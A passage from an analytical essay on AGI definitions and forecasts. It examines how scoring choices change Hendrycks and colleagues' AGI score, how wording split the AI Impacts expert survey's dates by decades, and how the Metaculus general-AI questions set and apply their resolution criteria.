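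A score of 100 also requires more than the definition suggests. For full marks at finding patterns, a system has to reach the 90th percentile of people on Raven's matrices, a well-known set of puzzles. Most people would fall short, probably including many well-educated ones. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that 100 points represents someone "highly proficient" who has mastered everything in the tests. The standard for science is looser. Top marks in two sciences out of three earn all the points, so a system could reach 100 after failing the biology exam. If the score is meant to measure an ordinary educated mind, the competition algebra adds irrelevant difficulty, and leaving out biology underrepresents what such a mind knows. Hendrycks and colleagues did not score a sample of adults, so nobody knows what a typical adult would get.

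Both models are now old, but in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores only for these two, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, reused the original paper's figures. The totals therefore can't be used to judge the systems behind the September 2026 announcements.

### What an average hides

Suppose a system gets 100 per cent on nine abilities and 0 on long-term memory storage. The arithmetic mean, which is what the AGI score uses, is

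(9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90

Hendrycks and colleagues mention such a system themselves and warn that it would have a form of "amnesia". The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the whole product zero:

(100⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0

Neither average seems right for a system with complete amnesia. The first lowers its score only modestly, and the second gives it the same score as a system that can't do anything.

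Fourati proposes a compromise. Both averages belong to the same family,

M_p = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores even more. Fourati calculates M_p for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. The system with amnesia would get about 38. GPT-4 drops from 27 to 7, and GPT-5 from 58 (its total in an earlier version of the paper) to 24.

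The formula is undefined if a score is zero and p is negative, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. With a billionth it would be 8, and with a true zero 0, so the 16 depends mostly on the size of the substitute. Fourati's combined measure is less sensitive to this choice, since using a true zero would lower GPT-5's score only from 24 to about 22.

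The best argument for a stricter average comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest component. An arithmetic mean instead lets strong components make up for weak ones. Fourati also points out that two settings of GPT-5 solved about 18 and 10 per cent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version of Chollet's test, and that these figures are closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak evidence, because the percentage solved depends on how hard the puzzles are.

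The choice of tests may matter more than the formula. Fourati also applied the formula to 17 ordinary benchmarks, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67 per cent, but none of the 17 tested memory from one session to the next. Fourati acknowledges that such a score reflects only what the benchmarks test.

### Equal weights

The score also gives every ability the same weight, ten points. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that this treats slowness and an inability to retain anything as equal weaknesses, even though a slow system can still learn and reason over time, while one that retains nothing can't build on its experience. Reynolds would base the weights partly on how closely each ability is tied to g in people and partly on which abilities the others depend on. An illustrative set of weights gives reasoning 14 per cent, general knowledge 13 per cent and speed 6 per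 cent.

These weights don't fix the problem, because memory storage gets only 7 per cent. The system with amnesia would rise from 90 to 93, and GPT-5 from 57 to 64, since the new weights favour the things it was already good at. Reynolds calls the weights a starting point and also proposes separate tests, including one that would expose the amnesia by checking whether a system still knows, after a delay, what someone taught it.

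Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights because they are agnostic about which abilities matter most in AI. They give reasoning no extra weight because they see no guarantee that machines that do well on reasoning tests will also do well on other mental tests, as people tend to. They accept that other weights could be reasonable, and they recommend publishing the full profile alongside the total. Their argument is a good reason not to borrow weights from human data, but it doesn't show that equal weights are right. Reynolds notes that treating all abilities as equally important is a strong claim too.

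In practice the weights are unequal. Sight has ten points of its own, but a system also needs it for two of the reasoning points and six of the working memory points, so at least 18 of the 100 points depend on sight. Poor vision also lowered the best models' scores for reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report that these models did 15 to 40 points better on a visual IQ test when they got the puzzles as text instead of images.

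### Different dates from the same results

With equal weights, the score rose 30 points in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. If it kept rising at that rate, it would gain the remaining 43 points and reach 100, the score for AGI, in about another 42 months.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Line reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reynolds's example weights | 30 | 64 | Early 2028 |
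| Equal weights | 27 | 57 | Early 2029 |
| Fourati's measure | 7 | 24 | 2036 |
| Geometric mean, with true zeros | 0 | 0 | Never |

The first three dates span eight years, although the models' answers are the same in every row. Smaller choices also affect the results. If Fourati had left out the negative values of p and averaged only from 0 to 1, the two models would have scored about 14 and 46, and the line would reach 100 in late 2029.

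However, every method in the table gives a system 100 only if it has full marks for all ten abilities, so the choice of method doesn't change when a system reaches 100. It does affect how close current systems seem to 100, and it can also determine whether a system passes a lower threshold. With equal weights and a threshold of 90, the system with amnesia would count as AGI. A threshold above 95 would exclude it, along with any system that had half marks or less for any ability.

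A straight-line forecast would be unreliable in any case. At least 12 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 did not have when it was scored, and a company can only add those once. GPT-5 also had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, so later models cannot gain points there. Fourati's measure is especially unlikely to rise steadily. For example, Fourati considers a future model that matches GPT-5 except that it scores 30 per cent for memory storage instead of 0. Its ordinary average would be 61, three points higher than GPT-5's, but its score on Fourati's measure would jump from 24 to about 55.

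Khoja, a co-author of the definition, based a forecast on a review of each ability. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary research and engineering to close most of the gaps, but they think memory storage needs a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models. Khoja put the chance that a company releases a model scoring above 95 at 50 per cent by the end of 2028 and 80 per cent by the end of 2030. In a later note accompanying Khoja and Hiscott's article, Khoja reported being more confident in this forecast after seeing newer models.

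This is much easier to check than most predictions about AGI because it specifies a test, a threshold and two dates. It also makes clear that the forecast depends mainly on memory. The grading is the weak point. Hendrycks and colleagues describe some tests only through examples and expect different people to estimate a system's score for themselves, so two careful graders could disagree about whether a model had reached 95.

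### People, machines and tools

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how people differ. It would miss an ability that all adults had to the same degree, even though a machine might lack it. Abilities that are separate in people might also not be separate in machines. Ilić and Gignac could not fit factors from a theory of human abilities to language models' scores. Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, because they use the theory to decide what to test and warn that correlations found in people may not hold for AI.

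That is a reasonable way to draw up a checklist, but some of the tests still rely on assumptions about the human mind, so measurement invariance remains a problem. One point depends on the Stroop task, where people take longer to name the colour of a word's ink if the word spells a different colour. A system passes if this delay is under 90 milliseconds. The point is meant to measure skill at naming things, but a machine might have no delay because it handles colours and words separately, and it is hard to see what that would reveal about this skill.

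The authors deliberately leave physical skill out of their score and list this as a limitation. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same theory but gives sensory and motor skill half the total, so a system that reasoned perfectly but had no senses or body would get 50 per cent. The theory doesn't show which score is right, because it is based on evidence about how people differ, which doesn't determine whether a mind needs a body to count as general.

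Hendrycks and colleagues separately name some other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. "Replacement AI" does nearly all work, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people, and "Pandemic AI" can create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. By their account, then, a low AGI score would not show that a system was safe.

"A Definition of AGI" also warns of "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to cover for a weakness. A model that can read a great deal of text at once may seem to remember a user because it is rereading all their old conversations. Web search can hide a model's tendency to invent facts. Many of the tests therefore ban outside tools, and memory storage must be tested in a new session.

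One objection is that people also use notebooks and search engines, and we don't consider them less intelligent for it. "A Definition of AGI" argues that relying on long texts takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that last days or weeks, and that looking things up is no substitute for learning from experience. This seems fair for the systems tested, but better tools could make it out of date.

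It is also unclear whether their ban on external tools, such as internet search, covers notes that a system writes for itself and reads in the next session. A harness, the software that supplies a model with memory, tools and instructions, could save such notes. Graders might then disagree on whether the system should get several points for memory storage or none. Three points would hardly affect the ordinary total, but they would raise the score of a model like GPT-5 by about 30 points on Fourati's measure.

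### Google DeepMind's list

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published its own list of ten abilities in the testing plan by Burnell and colleagues. The abilities are perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning and self-control), problem solving, and social cognition. The plan draws on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as psychology.

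| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and school subjects | Three abilities | No separate ability |
| Sight and hearing | Two abilities | One ability, perception |
| Memory and learning | Three kinds of memory | Memory and learning |
| Planning and changing approach | Two points within reasoning | Executive functions |
| Understanding other people | Mostly within reasoning and knowledge | Social cognition |
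| Knowing one's own limits | Partly, through a test for invented facts | Metacognition |
| Speed | One ability | No separate ability |

The treatment of knowledge would probably affect a score the most. Hendrycks and colleagues assign 30 points to general knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing, and GPT-5 got 29 of them, about half of its total. On DeepMind's list, those skills would count only where a test of another ability needed them. GPT-5 also got nothing for adapting when the rules of a task change without warning. It lost only one point for this, but the failure would matter more in a profile that treats executive functions as a separate ability. GPT-5 might therefore look further from human level on DeepMind's list, though nobody can be sure without scores.

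DeepMind's plan would also fill a gap in the earlier definition. Because a sample of adults would take the same tests, testers would know what a typical adult scores and would not have to borrow a pass mark from a school exam. But many of the tests did not exist yet. When Burnell and colleagues announced the plan, Google launched a competition with $200,000 in prizes for designing tests for five of the ten abilities.

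## The expert survey in which two wordings gave dates decades apart

Many statements about when experts expect AGI are based on a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group. AI Impacts asked about machines that could do all human work, without using the term AGI, and described them in two ways. In 2023 the median forecast, meaning the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, was 2047 for one description and 2116 for the other.

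Both dates come from a single survey of 2,778 researchers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and found email addresses for 92 per cent. They offered a $50 reward and kept the invitations vague, so that people with strong views about the future of AI would not be keener than others to take part. Fifteen per cent of the people they reached replied, which is normal for a survey this size. Grace and colleagues point out that the respondents were experts in AI research and had no special skill at forecasting.

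### Two descriptions of the same event

"High-level machine intelligence" arrives once "unaided machines" can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labour" arrives once, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it "better and more cheaply" than people. Both definitions came with instructions to ignore any advantage of simply being human, such as being acceptable on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

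These are very nearly the same event. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, and so does a lorry driver's. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, no occupation is out of their reach. Full automation therefore can't come later than high-level machine intelligence, though it could come a little earlier if some tasks belong to no occupation. For any year t,

P(every occupation by t) ≥ P(every task by t)

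Deciding what to do next and noticing when something has gone wrong are tasks too, so "every" covers them, and they don't show that a job is more than its tasks.

The forecasts broke this rule in all three editions of the survey with published results.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
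| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers took part in the 2016 survey. Their median forecasts for the two wordings were 77 years apart. The gap was 104 years in 2022 and 69 in 2023. It was never more than 21 years for the dates to which researchers gave a 10 per cent chance. Wording also affects how much researchers seem to have changed their minds between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Their median forecast moved 13 years earlier when the question was about tasks and 48 years earlier when it was about occupations.

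These forecasts are out of date, since the respondents gave them in October 2023, before the first reasoning models, but they are still good evidence about how wording affects a forecast.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. Half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of the event. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and either 40 or 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence, respondents who named years saw a 50 per cent chance within 17 years, while those who gave probabilities saw a 50 per cent chance within 34.

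To get a single date, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) uses the original answers. The table shows the median answer to each question.

| What respondents gave | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
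| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

If people had consistent beliefs, the form of the question wouldn't matter. Someone who sees an even chance after 20 years should answer "50 per cent" when asked for the chance after 20 years, but the typical answer was 30 per cent. The table also shows the gap between tasks and occupations in both forms of the question. The statistical method can make that gap larger or smaller but didn't create it, because it was there before anyone fitted a curve.

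Wording affected the forecasts more than some differences between the respondents did. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others did. The gap between the two forms of the question was 17 years, and the gap between asking about tasks and asking about occupations was 69 years.

### Which explanations the data can test

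The seven-decade gap is very unlikely to come from differences between the people who answered the two questions. The survey software assigned the questions at random, with 1,714 people answering about tasks and 774 about occupations, and chance differences between groups that large could hardly produce such a gap. The low response rate doesn't explain it either, because if mostly enthusiasts replied, both dates would be too early but the gap would remain.

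Another difference is that only the people who answered about tasks had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Perhaps the others expected a war or some other disaster to delay automation. A rough calculation shows how pessimistic they would have to be. The typical respondent gave tasks a 50 per cent chance within 40 years and occupations a 10 per cent chance within 50. Suppose a disaster would stop progress completely, and call its probability d. Then

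0.5 × (1 − d) = 0.1

and d is 0.8. Respondents would have needed to think a disaster of that kind about 80 per cent likely within half a century, or more, since the chance for tasks would have risen further between year 40 and year 50. A few may have thought so, but it is hard to believe of the typical AI researcher.

Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". The survey offers some evidence on this, because the occupation question asked respondents to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Their most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts and media (39). If respondents saw manual work as the main obstacle to automation, they would presumably have named plumbers and electricians more often. But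 healthcare includes surgeons and nurses, so physical work may still explain part of the gap.

Respondents may also not have taken "every task" literally. Elsewhere in the survey, AI Impacts asked about 39 specific tasks, including folding laundry and writing a pop song, and "every task" may have suggested a long list of such things. The median forecast for a machine that could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 2050, three years after the 2047 forecast for machines that could beat people at every task. This suggests that some people read "every" as "nearly every", although the two forecasts aren't strictly contradictory, since a machine could be better than mathematicians at such problems and still fail to solve one.

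Respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and predicted when machines would actually take over the jobs. "Occupation" seems more likely than "task" to bring to mind licences, unions and employers who are slow to change. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this mistake in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, when they say that full automation of labour "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". In one chapter they also give high-level machine intelligence the definition from an older survey, which required only "most human professions" and a "typical human" standard. Language models drafted most of the review, but the human authors checked it and missed both mistakes. The misreading is easy to make, but the 2023 answers can't show how many respondents made it, because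 AI Impacts did not ask when adoption would happen.

The order of the questions could also matter. Before giving a date for all occupations, people gave dates for lorry drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then for the especially difficult job they had chosen themselves. This could make the final date later in two ways. First, thinking about hard cases reminds people how much "all" includes. If 20 jobs each had an independent 95 per cent chance of being automatable by some year, the chance for all 20 would be only 36 per cent. Real jobs are not independent, but people who consider "all work" as a single thing may overlook this effect altogether. Second, someone who has already given 30, 40 and 60 years for single jobs may feel obliged to give a larger number for all of them.

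AI Impacts noticed the pattern in its 2016 results. Among people who gave probabilities, the chance of the event within twenty years was 10 per cent when the question was about high-level machine intelligence, and 0.01 per cent when questions about specific jobs came before one about all jobs. The comparison can't separate the effect of the list of jobs from that of the word "occupations", because the people who saw the list also saw that word.

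The data are therefore strong evidence against explaining the gap by different respondents or fear of disruption, and weaker evidence against explaining it by physical work. They can't distinguish between three other explanations, which are a loose reading of "every", confusion with adoption, and the order of the questions. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, an essay on the gap, found no explanation fully satisfactory and suggested that several may act together. In the October 2025 journal version of the survey paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues still say they do not know what accounts for the gap.

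A survey could test whether the later dates came from the word "occupation" or from the list of jobs that preceded it. Some people would get the occupation question without the list, and others would get the task question after it. Later dates from the first group would suggest that the word was responsible, and later dates from the second would suggest that the order of the questions was. AI Impacts could also ask each person for two dates, one for when automation becomes possible and one for when it becomes common, so that anyone who wanted to predict adoption could do so separately. A tighter definition alone might not help much, because the existing wording already explicitly excluded adoption.

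### One date from two answers

Adamczewski argues that AI Impacts should combine the two sets of answers because they concern the same thing. Weighting the sets equally, and combining respondents by the median instead of the average, gives a 20 per cent chance by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103.

Part of the argument for a combined date is that it would make it harder to choose the more convenient result. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the survey paper and found seven that reported at least one of the two forecasts. One gave both. The other six gave only the forecast for tasks, so readers would not learn from them that the same survey also produced a date in the next century.

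A combined date may not describe anything. If many respondents took the occupation question to be about adoption, 2073 mixes when machines will be able to do the work with when employers will let them. Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already combines people who named years with people who gave probabilities, although their answers also differ a lot. That is a fair point about consistency, but both of those groups were given the same definition. It seems better to publish both dates side by side and say that nobody knows why they differ.

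Respondents were sharply divided even on the question about occupations. Adamczewski found that one large group put the chance of full automation by 2100 near zero and another put it near certainty. The date of 2116 falls between the two groups' views, and few people in either would give it as their own forecast. The groups may have read the question differently, or they may really disagree about AI.

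### Forecasts for events that really do differ

Tasks and occupations gave very different dates for nearly the same event. Questions that set very different standards can also get nearly the same date. In 2019 another group surveyed researchers from two of the same conferences, using a much lower standard: machines only had to do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a median forecast of 2060 from 296 researchers. AI Impacts got 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022 for machines that beat people at every task. A lower standard should bring the date forward, but there is no sign that it did. The samples and years differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it adds to the suspicion that many people answer a general question about human-level machines and pay little attention to the details.

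A 2022 tournament shows in more detail how forecasts change with the definition. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. They argued in teams for four months and revised their forecasts until the end of October. Some also answered a questionnaire afterwards. Hadshar, writing with the institute, compares forecasts for several versions of advanced AI.

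| Event | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, by 2050 | 21% | 46% |
| One AI system passes four set tests | 50% by 2060 | 50% by 2046 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or has a comparable effect, by 2070 | 13% | 25% |
| "Transformative AI": world output in some year is over 15% above its previous peak, by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% |
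| World output in some year is over 15% above its previous peak, by 2100 | 3% | 10% |

The four tests were a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, questions from many fields, programming problems, and learning an old video game quickly. Superforecasters gave a 50 per cent chance that a machine would pass them by 2060, but only a 13 per cent chance that AI could replace human labour by 2070. Both forecasts can be reasonable, because a system might pass all four tests and still be unable to run a hotel. It could also replace workers without making the world economy grow by 15 per cent in a year.

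The forecasts for labour and growth by 2070 came from the questionnaire, which participants answered alone and with no incentive to be accurate. ChatGPT was released while they were filling it in. The question about growth by 2100 appeared in both the tournament and the questionnaire. Superforecasters gave almost the same answer each time (2.75 per cent, then 3), while the experts' answers were less stable. The change of setting therefore probably doesn't explain why the superforecasters' other forecasts differed so much.

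The last two rows of the table show the same kind of mistake that AI Impacts found. Both rows describe the same growth in output, but the second has a deadline of 2100, thirty years later than the first. Its probability should therefore be at least as high, yet both groups gave a lower one. The main difference in wording was that one question used the label "transformative AI" and the other mentioned only economic output. The label may have made people think of AI, while the question without it may have made them think of how rare such growth has been.

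### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but its October 2025 *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon". More recent forecasts come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025 to question the same group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This definition is much more precise than "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's Charter.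 It also leaves out robots and allows machines to be more expensive than people, so the dates can't be compared directly with 2047 or 2116.

The typical expert on the panel gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median date of 2047. It would be easy to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but the date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is

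0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or 40 per cent. To reach 50 per cent overall, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5 per cent, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That point is halfway between the forecasts for 2050 and 2065, which gives about 2057 or 2058. This is only approximate, because the 80 per cent and the dates are medians that may come from different people. Still, leaving out the condition moves the apparent date by seven or eight years.

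A footnote to the same article defines AGI differently, as a system that beats the top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard of skill than the 90th percentile, but it doesn't require success in every occupation and has no limit on cost.

The forecast is also partly about opinion, since it depends on what most panellists will agree to. The institute had already had trouble with a question of this type. When it published the panel's first results in November 2025, it reported a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the panellists had estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress. Someone who answered 23 per cent could still have been sure that most of the panel would not choose it. Readers pointed this out, and the institute corrected the wording, according to comments on the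 Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

Narrower questions avoid much of this problem. The 2026 panel also predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80 per cent success, measured by the time a human expert would need. The typical expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. In May, before the panel had finished answering, the research organisation METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Forecasters could immediately compare that result with their predictions, although it doesn't show when AGI will arrive.

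### Comparing forecasts with different endpoints

Sarma and colleagues recommend asking whether a forecast is about when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, or when it measurably changes society. They say a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Productivity gains across whole industries came two to four decades after American factories adopted electricity. AI may spread faster, since ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that platforms such as Metaculus probably get earlier dates because their AGI questions need criteria that someone can check, and so ask about something narrower.

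Two forecasters can report different AGI dates even if both are predicting when a capability will first exist. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on this timetable:

| Year | What AI can do for the first time |
|---|---|
| 2030 | The computer work of a typical office professional |
| 2034 | A whole research project without help |
| 2037 | Most skilled manual jobs, using robots |
| 2040 | Every job, better and more cheaply than people |

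Ana and Ben expect the same timetable for AI progress, but Ana uses "AGI" for an AI office worker and Ben uses it for a machine that can do every job. Ana therefore reports 2030 and Ben reports 2040, and a newspaper could say that experts disagree by a decade. Averaging their dates gives 2035, a year in which neither expects AGI to arrive. New evidence won't bring their dates closer. If progress turns out to be two years ahead of the timetable, Ana will say 2028 and Ben 2038.

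To find out how much of the gap is real, someone can ask Ben for a date under Ana's definition. The gap then splits into two parts:

Ben's AGI date − Ana's AGI date = (Ben's date for every job − Ben's date for office work) + (Ben's date for office work − Ana's date for office work)

The first bracketed part comes from the definitions, and the second from different expectations about AI. Here they are 10 years and 0 years. If Ben expected office work in 2037 instead, they would be 3 years and 7 years, and most of the disagreement would come from different expectations. The same check would be useful when comparing a company's prediction with an expert survey.

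Agreeing on definitions would not end the argument. Sarma and colleagues say that people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data. Short-term results may not settle who is right, either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 had predicted the events of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later.

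## The Metaculus questions on when general AI will arrive

Survey respondents have to decide for themselves what a phrase like "every task" covers. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, reduces this ambiguity by giving each question resolution criteria, the written rules for settling it. It has an easier question about "weakly general" AI and a harder one about "general" AI, and people often quote their median forecasts as dates for AGI. Although the rules for these questions are much more specific than the wording of most surveys, the easier question's median date moved a year and a half later between the end of 2024 and June 2026, while AI was improving quickly.

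Anyone can forecast on Metaculus by spreading probability over the possible dates, and can revise the forecast at any time. Metaculus combines the forecasts into a "community prediction", giving recent ones more weight, and publishes the median and the range that contains the middle half of the probability. Forecasters earn points for accuracy once a question is over, but that could take a very long time for these two questions. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), stays open until 2200 if nothing settles it, and in September 2025 forecasters collectively gave a 2.2 per cent chance that it would still be unsettled then.

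Metaculus's professional forecasters are more accurate than its community prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the best AI forecasters of May 2026 were approaching the community prediction's accuracy but were still far behind the professionals.

### Four tests for weakly general AI

The easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, January 2020), asked for the date when someone would publicly announce a single system that could meet four criteria. The wording copied in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) describes the criteria as "all easily completable by a typical college-educated human".

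Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, judged in February 2026 that AI had met all but one of the criteria.

| Criterion | What a system has to do | Mollick's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize", a chatbot award | GPT-4.5 |
| Winograd schemas | Score at least 90 per cent on a robust version of this language test | GPT-3 |
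| SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile of students, working from images of the exam pages | GPT-4 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Learn this Atari game from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | None yet |

The Turing test criterion is open to dispute because it doesn't specify how expert or hostile the judges should be. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called it the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one in which someone actively tries to make the machine fail. A determined judge can also easily expose a commercial chatbot by asking for something its rules forbid, since the refusal gives the machine away but has nothing to do with its intelligence.

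A Winograd schema is a puzzle about what a pronoun refers to. In "The piano wouldn't go through the door because it was too wide", the word "it" means the piano, but if "wide" becomes "narrow", it means the door. Statistics about which words tend to occur together were not supposed to be enough to pass the test. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* reports that statistical methods did far better than anyone expected, so a high score may not show that a system understands the sentences. Mollick's choice of GPT-3 is also doubtful, because in OpenAI's own tests it scored well below 90 per cent on Winogrande, the version that the question gives as an example.

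The SAT is an American university entrance exam. The original criterion allowed fewer than ten SAT papers in the system's training data, but AI companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders could hardly check whether GPT-4 complied. By 2026 Metaculus had dropped this limit, which made the criterion easier to check but allowed a system to pass by memorising old papers, something the limit was presumably meant to prevent. The pass mark also seems too high for a set of tasks that a typical graduate is supposed to find easy, because about three quarters of the students who take the exam score lower.

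In Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 video game, the player explores underground rooms, collecting keys and avoiding traps. It is hard for AI because points are rare, so a program that tries moves at random may learn nothing for a long time. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark in 2020, but only after the equivalent of years of play. The 100-hour limit makes the criterion a test of how efficiently a system learns, which is much closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than the other three criteria are. A language model may also have been trained on walkthroughs of the game, which was hardly a concern in 2020, and the wording doesn't make clear whether such a model would be learning from "just visual inputs".

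### One system, and three judges

The same system must pass all four tests. The question describes a "unified" system as one that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while playing the game. A collection of specialised programs sharing one interface would not count.

Mollick's three passes belong to three different models, so they don't meet this condition. A newer model could very likely do everything the older ones did, but someone would have to show it, or its developers would have to make a "confident credible statement" that it could. That statement has to be about these criteria, so a company's announcement that it has built AGI is not enough. The harder question has a similar rule and was still open on 6 December 2026, after the September announcements that AGI had arrived.

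The condition is also weaker than it looks. A company could train an ordinary language model further on Winograd schemas, SAT problems and this one game. The resulting single network could describe what it was doing, but it might be no better than before at anything else. The four tests would then sample too little of general ability to represent it.

If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote. The author chooses both experts "in good faith". This is a practical way to handle vague wording and is better than leaving a question open forever, but forecasters are then partly predicting the opinions of three people, two of them not yet named. Any two of the three could decide how adversarial a Turing test has to be, or whether a model that had read a walkthrough really learned the game.

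The answer would also be backdated. The official date is when the system's abilities first became public, even if the vote comes later.

### The harder question and the model car

The harder question also has four criteria, which only "at least some humans" need to be able to meet. Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, lists them in full in its copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

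| Criterion | What a system has to do |
|---|---|
| Turing test | Pass a two-hour test with text, images and audio, against judges instructed to expose it |
| Robotics | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people |
| Knowledge | Average at least 90 per cent on the MMLU test of academic subjects |
| Programming | Solve at least 90 per cent of the interview-level problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each |

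AI has met the knowledge criterion, since leading models were scoring above 90 per cent on MMLU by early 2025. An older version of the question also required at least 75 per cent in every subject. Metaculus had removed that condition by February 2026, as a copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* shows. A system can now make up for a very weak subject with strong ones. Averaging causes the same problem in Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score.

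The programming criterion is less clear. Longterm Wiki summarises an analysis from the time of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 models that found AI close to meeting the language and reasoning criteria but behind on coding and robotics. Models have become much better at programming since then, and the best should have little difficulty scoring 90 per cent on interview problems. But developers now rarely report results on APPS, so a model could meet the criterion without anyone publishing its score.

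There is no agreed standard for passing the Turing test either. The harder Metaculus question at least specifies hostile judges, and one successful demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed.

The model car requirement is probably the furthest from being met. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) introduced a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot. A model practises each of ten household and industrial tasks five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then tries the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The changing scenes make this a more general test than building one car, but it is simulated, and a real model car has many small parts that have to fit together. The test was still a research preview, released a month after a similar one with real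 robot arms, so public measurement of this ability was only beginning.

The robotics criterion requires physical skill, which common definitions of AGI have dropped. A system that could do all office work would therefore not qualify if it handled tools poorly.

The two questions also differ in how they can resolve. The harder one can resolve through a demonstration, a statement by the developers, or a vote by the question's author and two chosen experts. In the easier one, the vote is used only to settle disputes.

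### How the dates moved

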